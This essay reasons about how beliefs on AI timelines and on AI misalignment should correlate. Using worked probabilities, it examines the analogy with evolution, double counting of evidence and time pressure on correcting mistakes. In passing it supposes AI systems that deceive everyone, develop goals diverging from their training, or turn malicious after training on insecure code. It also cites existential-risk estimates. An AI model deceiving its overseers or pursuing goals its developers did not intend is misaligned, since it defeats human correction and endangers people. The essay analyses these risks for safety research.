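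If a critic then persuades them that E is only 20 per cent likely, their probability of short timelines falls to 0.46, of misalignment to 0.28, and of both to 0.148. If they gave E no credence, they would still assign 0.4 to short timelines and 0.2 to misalignment, for reasons unrelated to evolution.

But suppose the critic's point was that backpropagation assigns credit far better than selection does. That is a reason to expect AI sooner, yet the calculation lowers the probability of short timelines. The mistake is in E, which treats "evolution is a good guide" as a single claim that is either true or false for every purpose.

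### A premise for each conclusion

The timelines argument requires that engineers can find intelligence at least about as well as evolution did, while the misalignment argument requires that gradient descent leaves a system's goals as undetermined as natural selection left ours. We can give each premise a credence of 50 per cent, keep the other numbers, and assume for now that the premises are independent.

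| Version of the example | Short timelines | Misalignment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared premise at 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| One shared premise at 20% | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.148 |
| Two premises, each at 50% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Misalignment premise lowered to 20% | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.154 |
| The same, with short timelines raised to 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.182 |

The correlation between the two conclusions disappears once their premises are separate. News that AI will arrive soon still makes the timelines premise more credible, but that premise no longer has any bearing on what goals AI systems will have. The probability that both conclusions are true is then the product of their individual probabilities.

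The last row comes closest to the effect that the critic's point about backpropagation should have, although its drop in the probability of misalignment is larger than that point alone would justify. Early AI becomes more likely, but the probability of AI that is both early and misaligned falls from 0.22 to 0.182. To keep it at 0.22, the same difference would have had to raise the probability of short timelines to 0.79.

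The premises are probably linked, since someone who thinks gradient descent is much like selection will tend to accept both. If both are true 35 per cent of the time, instead of the 25 per cent that independence implies, the chance of both conclusions is 0.232. With each premise at 50 per cent, even a perfect link brings that chance only to 0.25. In this example, the chance of both conclusions depends much more on how far each difference moves each premise than on how closely the premises are linked.

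If people disagreed only about E and otherwise shared the numbers above, anyone who expected AI sooner would also think misalignment more likely. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) asked 59 people at a conference on existential risk when they thought AGI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and how likely they thought human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to think disaster more likely, but the correlation was only −0.25, so dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in the risk estimates. If there were no relationship, a correlation this strong would still turn up by chance in about one survey in eighteen. One commenter noted that people who think AGI is far away rarely become leaders in AI safety, so the survey may understate how much the two beliefs go together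 among people in general.

Some of the correlation between such beliefs may have nothing to do with premises. *Against a general factor of doom* (Heninger, 2022) describes a survey in which the climate experts who expected the worst damage, and had the least confidence in current policies, were also the most opposed to deliberately cooling the planet. This seemed backwards to Heninger, who guessed that people settle on an overall level of doom and then answer every particular question to match it. He wondered whether AI alignment researchers do the same, though he had no good evidence that they do. He suggests, among other things, picking answers to such questions at random and trying to describe a plausible future that fits them. This is easy for timelines and misalignment. For example, AI could come in 2030 and be honest because honesty was simple to train, or come in 2070 and deceive everyone.

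### Keeping the comparison for one conclusion only

Someone can accept evolution as evidence about when AI will arrive and reject it as evidence about what AI will want, if they have a reason that applies to only one of the two arguments. The timelines argument requires only that gradient descent be at least as good a search as natural selection, while the misalignment argument requires the two processes to be similar. So a person who thinks gradient descent is a much better search, and that developers can choose what it rewards, has good grounds for keeping the first argument and doubting the second.

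The same combination is selective if the reason for rejecting evolution is general. Someone might say that we can't learn anything from evolution because it is a single case and so different from AI training, and then argue that AI must be close because even evolution produced a brain. Their objection applies just as much to the argument about timelines.

Yudkowsky seems to have made the opposite choice, rejecting the comparison with evolution for timelines but using it for misalignment. *Biological Anchors* reports that he rejected Cotra's method and expected AI earlier than she did. He objected that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount one needed doesn't indicate how much the other will need. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* describes the comparison with evolution as his and Soares's primary argument that alignment by gradient descent will fail.

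One can consistently doubt that evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP is relevant to how much computation engineers need and still think that selecting for outward results doesn't determine a system's goals. This combination is harder to defend if engineers use less computation because they understand what they are building, since the same understanding might help them choose better rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares's separate argument, that developers won't correct their mistakes in time, then has to be supported without the comparison to evolution.

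In *The Standard Analogy*, the pessimistic character grants that gradient descent and natural selection differ but thinks the differences are irrelevant to the lesson he draws. This reply is fair only if he can name the feature his lesson depends on. He points to parental love, which has become less closely connected to genetic fitness as people have gained more options. A critic can then ask whether an AI's goals would also diverge from what it was trained to do as it gained more options.

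In answer to Mowshowitz, Pope proposes a stricter test. It starts with something that evolution and AI training have in common, then works out what that would lead to in each process, since it may play a different part in each. For example, if learners simply did what their rewards trained them to do, modern people would still behave differently from their ancestors, who learned in other surroundings. An AI system trained this way would do what its developers rewarded. So the behaviour of modern people is not evidence against this account of learning, or a reason to worry about AI.

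Mowshowitz had also complained that Pope often cites similarities between people and AI when they are reassuring. Pope's test partly defends him against this complaint. Brains and neural networks both learn by adjusting connections, so he can use brains as evidence about matters such as how little data a learner needs, even if he ignores evolution. But the test must also apply to unwelcome similarities. If the effects of a kind upbringing are evidence that training can instil kindness, then well-brought-up people who abuse power once they get it are evidence that such training can fail.

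*The Evolution Argument Sucks* criticizes a different kind of selectivity, in which people want to "have it both ways". They present evolution as an accurate model of AI training when they want to persuade someone, but call it a mere metaphor when someone finds a flaw. Their listeners may keep the confidence they gained from the model even after it has been reduced to a metaphor.

People who accept the comparison can also disagree about what it implies about misalignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell treats evolution as good evidence and concludes that it succeeded. We can represent a view like his by returning to the single premise E at 50 per cent and making misalignment less likely if E is true (0.1) than if it is false (0.2). The chance of both conclusions is now 0.075, slightly less than the 0.0825 we would get by multiplying the two conclusions' separate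 probabilities. For someone with these beliefs, news that AI was coming soon would be mildly reassuring about its goals.

### Counting the same difference twice

A critic of the misalignment argument might list four differences between evolution and AI training:

1. What an animal learns disappears when it dies.
2. Selection can't directly set an adult's goals, because it can only change the genes that build a brain.
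3. Each generation has to repeat the experience of the last, so evolution needed an enormous amount of it.
4. Ancestral and modern humans were separate learners, not one learner that changed its behaviour.

These four objections all follow from the fact that animals mostly inherit genes and not the contents of their parents' brains. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* relies on the same fact to explain the human jump in ability.

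Suppose learning this one fact should halve the odds that evolution is a good guide to an AI's goals. Someone who started with even odds would move to one to two, or 33 per cent. If they halved the odds again for each item on the list, they would end up at one to sixteen, or about 6 per cent. In the earlier example, this would lower the probability of misalignment from 0.40 to 0.22, when it should fall only to 0.33. Each new difference should count only for what it adds to the ones already considered. The second item might still add a little if, say, someone had thought that genes could describe goals quite precisely.

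We can tell that two differences are separate by finding a case that has one without the other. Evolution strategies change a model's weights directly but don't use backpropagation, so precise credit assignment is separate from direct access to the weights. Dog breeders choose what to select for but still have to work through genes, and AlphaZero learned by gradient descent without any human text, so developers' choice of reward and their use of human writing should each count for something on their own.

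Arguments about AI often contain hidden repetition of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compares the views of two computer scientists, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, on whether people can keep advanced AI under control. It finds five disagreements, but four follow from the first, which is about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. Someone who sides with LeCun on all five therefore has only one independent reason to agree with him.

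Supporters of the misalignment argument can make the same mistake with examples. Sucralose and contraception both come from one species whose desires took shape before it had much control over its surroundings, so they aren't independent confirmations, and a third example from modern life would add little.

A forecaster can also easily count the same difference twice, once through the comparison with evolution and again through direct evidence. METR measured its time horizons on models that developers had trained by gradient descent, so the trend already includes whatever advantage gradient descent has over selection. A forecaster who relies on that trend shouldn't move the predicted date earlier again because backpropagation is efficient. Similarly, the models that became malicious after training on insecure code had already read an enormous amount of human writing, so nobody should discount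 those results on the grounds that AI systems, unlike evolved animals, learn human concepts.

However, one difference can affect both conclusions, so using it for both isn't double counting. For example, backpropagation can make early AI more likely and also remove one reason to expect misalignment, as in the last row of the table.

### Less time to correct mistakes

Short timelines can make misalignment more dangerous even if we reject the comparison with evolution, because they leave researchers less time to learn how to train AI safely and governments less time to prepare. The forecaster Eli Lifland, writing on LessWrong as elifland, tried to estimate this effect some years ago.

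| When AGI arrives | Chance that it arrives then | Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

He says these are rough translations of his intuitions. He thought the date would matter most if success required a lot of difficult technical work, and hardly at all if alignment was easy. If success depended on governments and companies agreeing to slow down, he wasn't sure a later date would help much, because by then the leading developers might be people who didn't care about alignment.

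A commenter on his post pointed out that someone who expects AGI by 2030 and is asked to imagine it arriving in 2042 has to explain the delay. Perhaps an accident led to a worldwide ban, which lasted until North Korea built AGI anyway. That world could be more dangerous than one in which AGI was just harder to build, because computers would have become much more powerful during the ban. So how someone's risk estimate changes with the arrival date doesn't directly measure how much safer an extra ten years would make us.

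We can add time pressure to the earlier example. Suppose developers would correct a wrong goal in time in half of cases if AI arrives late, but in only a quarter if it arrives soon. If the probability of misalignment is 0.28, the chance of AI having a wrong goal that goes uncorrected is 0.14 if it arrives late and 0.21 if it arrives soon. The two conclusions are correlated again, this time without any premise about evolution.

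At the start of the example, with short timelines at 0.55 and misalignment at 0.40, the overall chance of an uncorrected wrong goal was 0.255. A difference that raises short timelines to 0.65 and lowers misalignment to 0.28 reduces it to 0.186. But a difference that only raises short timelines, and has no bearing on goals, increases it to 0.265. Good news about the efficiency of gradient descent can therefore be slightly bad news about safety. (Anyone whose estimate of misalignment already allowed for hurried developers shouldn't make this adjustment again.)

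How much an extra year helps alignment research depends on when it comes. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to learn much from them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks researchers can learn far more from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, what matters is how long researchers can study capable systems before those systems become too dangerous, and we can't work that out from a forecast of the arrival date.

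Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. If he is right, a year or two would be far too short. He also doubts that modest measures would gain much time. One proposal would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. His group modelled such a rule, applied to every improvement from January 2027, and found that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. He gives these figures as the middle of very wide ranges.

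Developers' choices help determine the date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the outcome depends on how people build and govern the technology. Some of the same choices affect both conclusions. Two companies in a race have a reason to release their models sooner and test them less, so early AI would more often be badly tested. This is another reason why even someone who ignores evolution can't multiply the probabilities of early AI and misaligned AI to get the chance of both.
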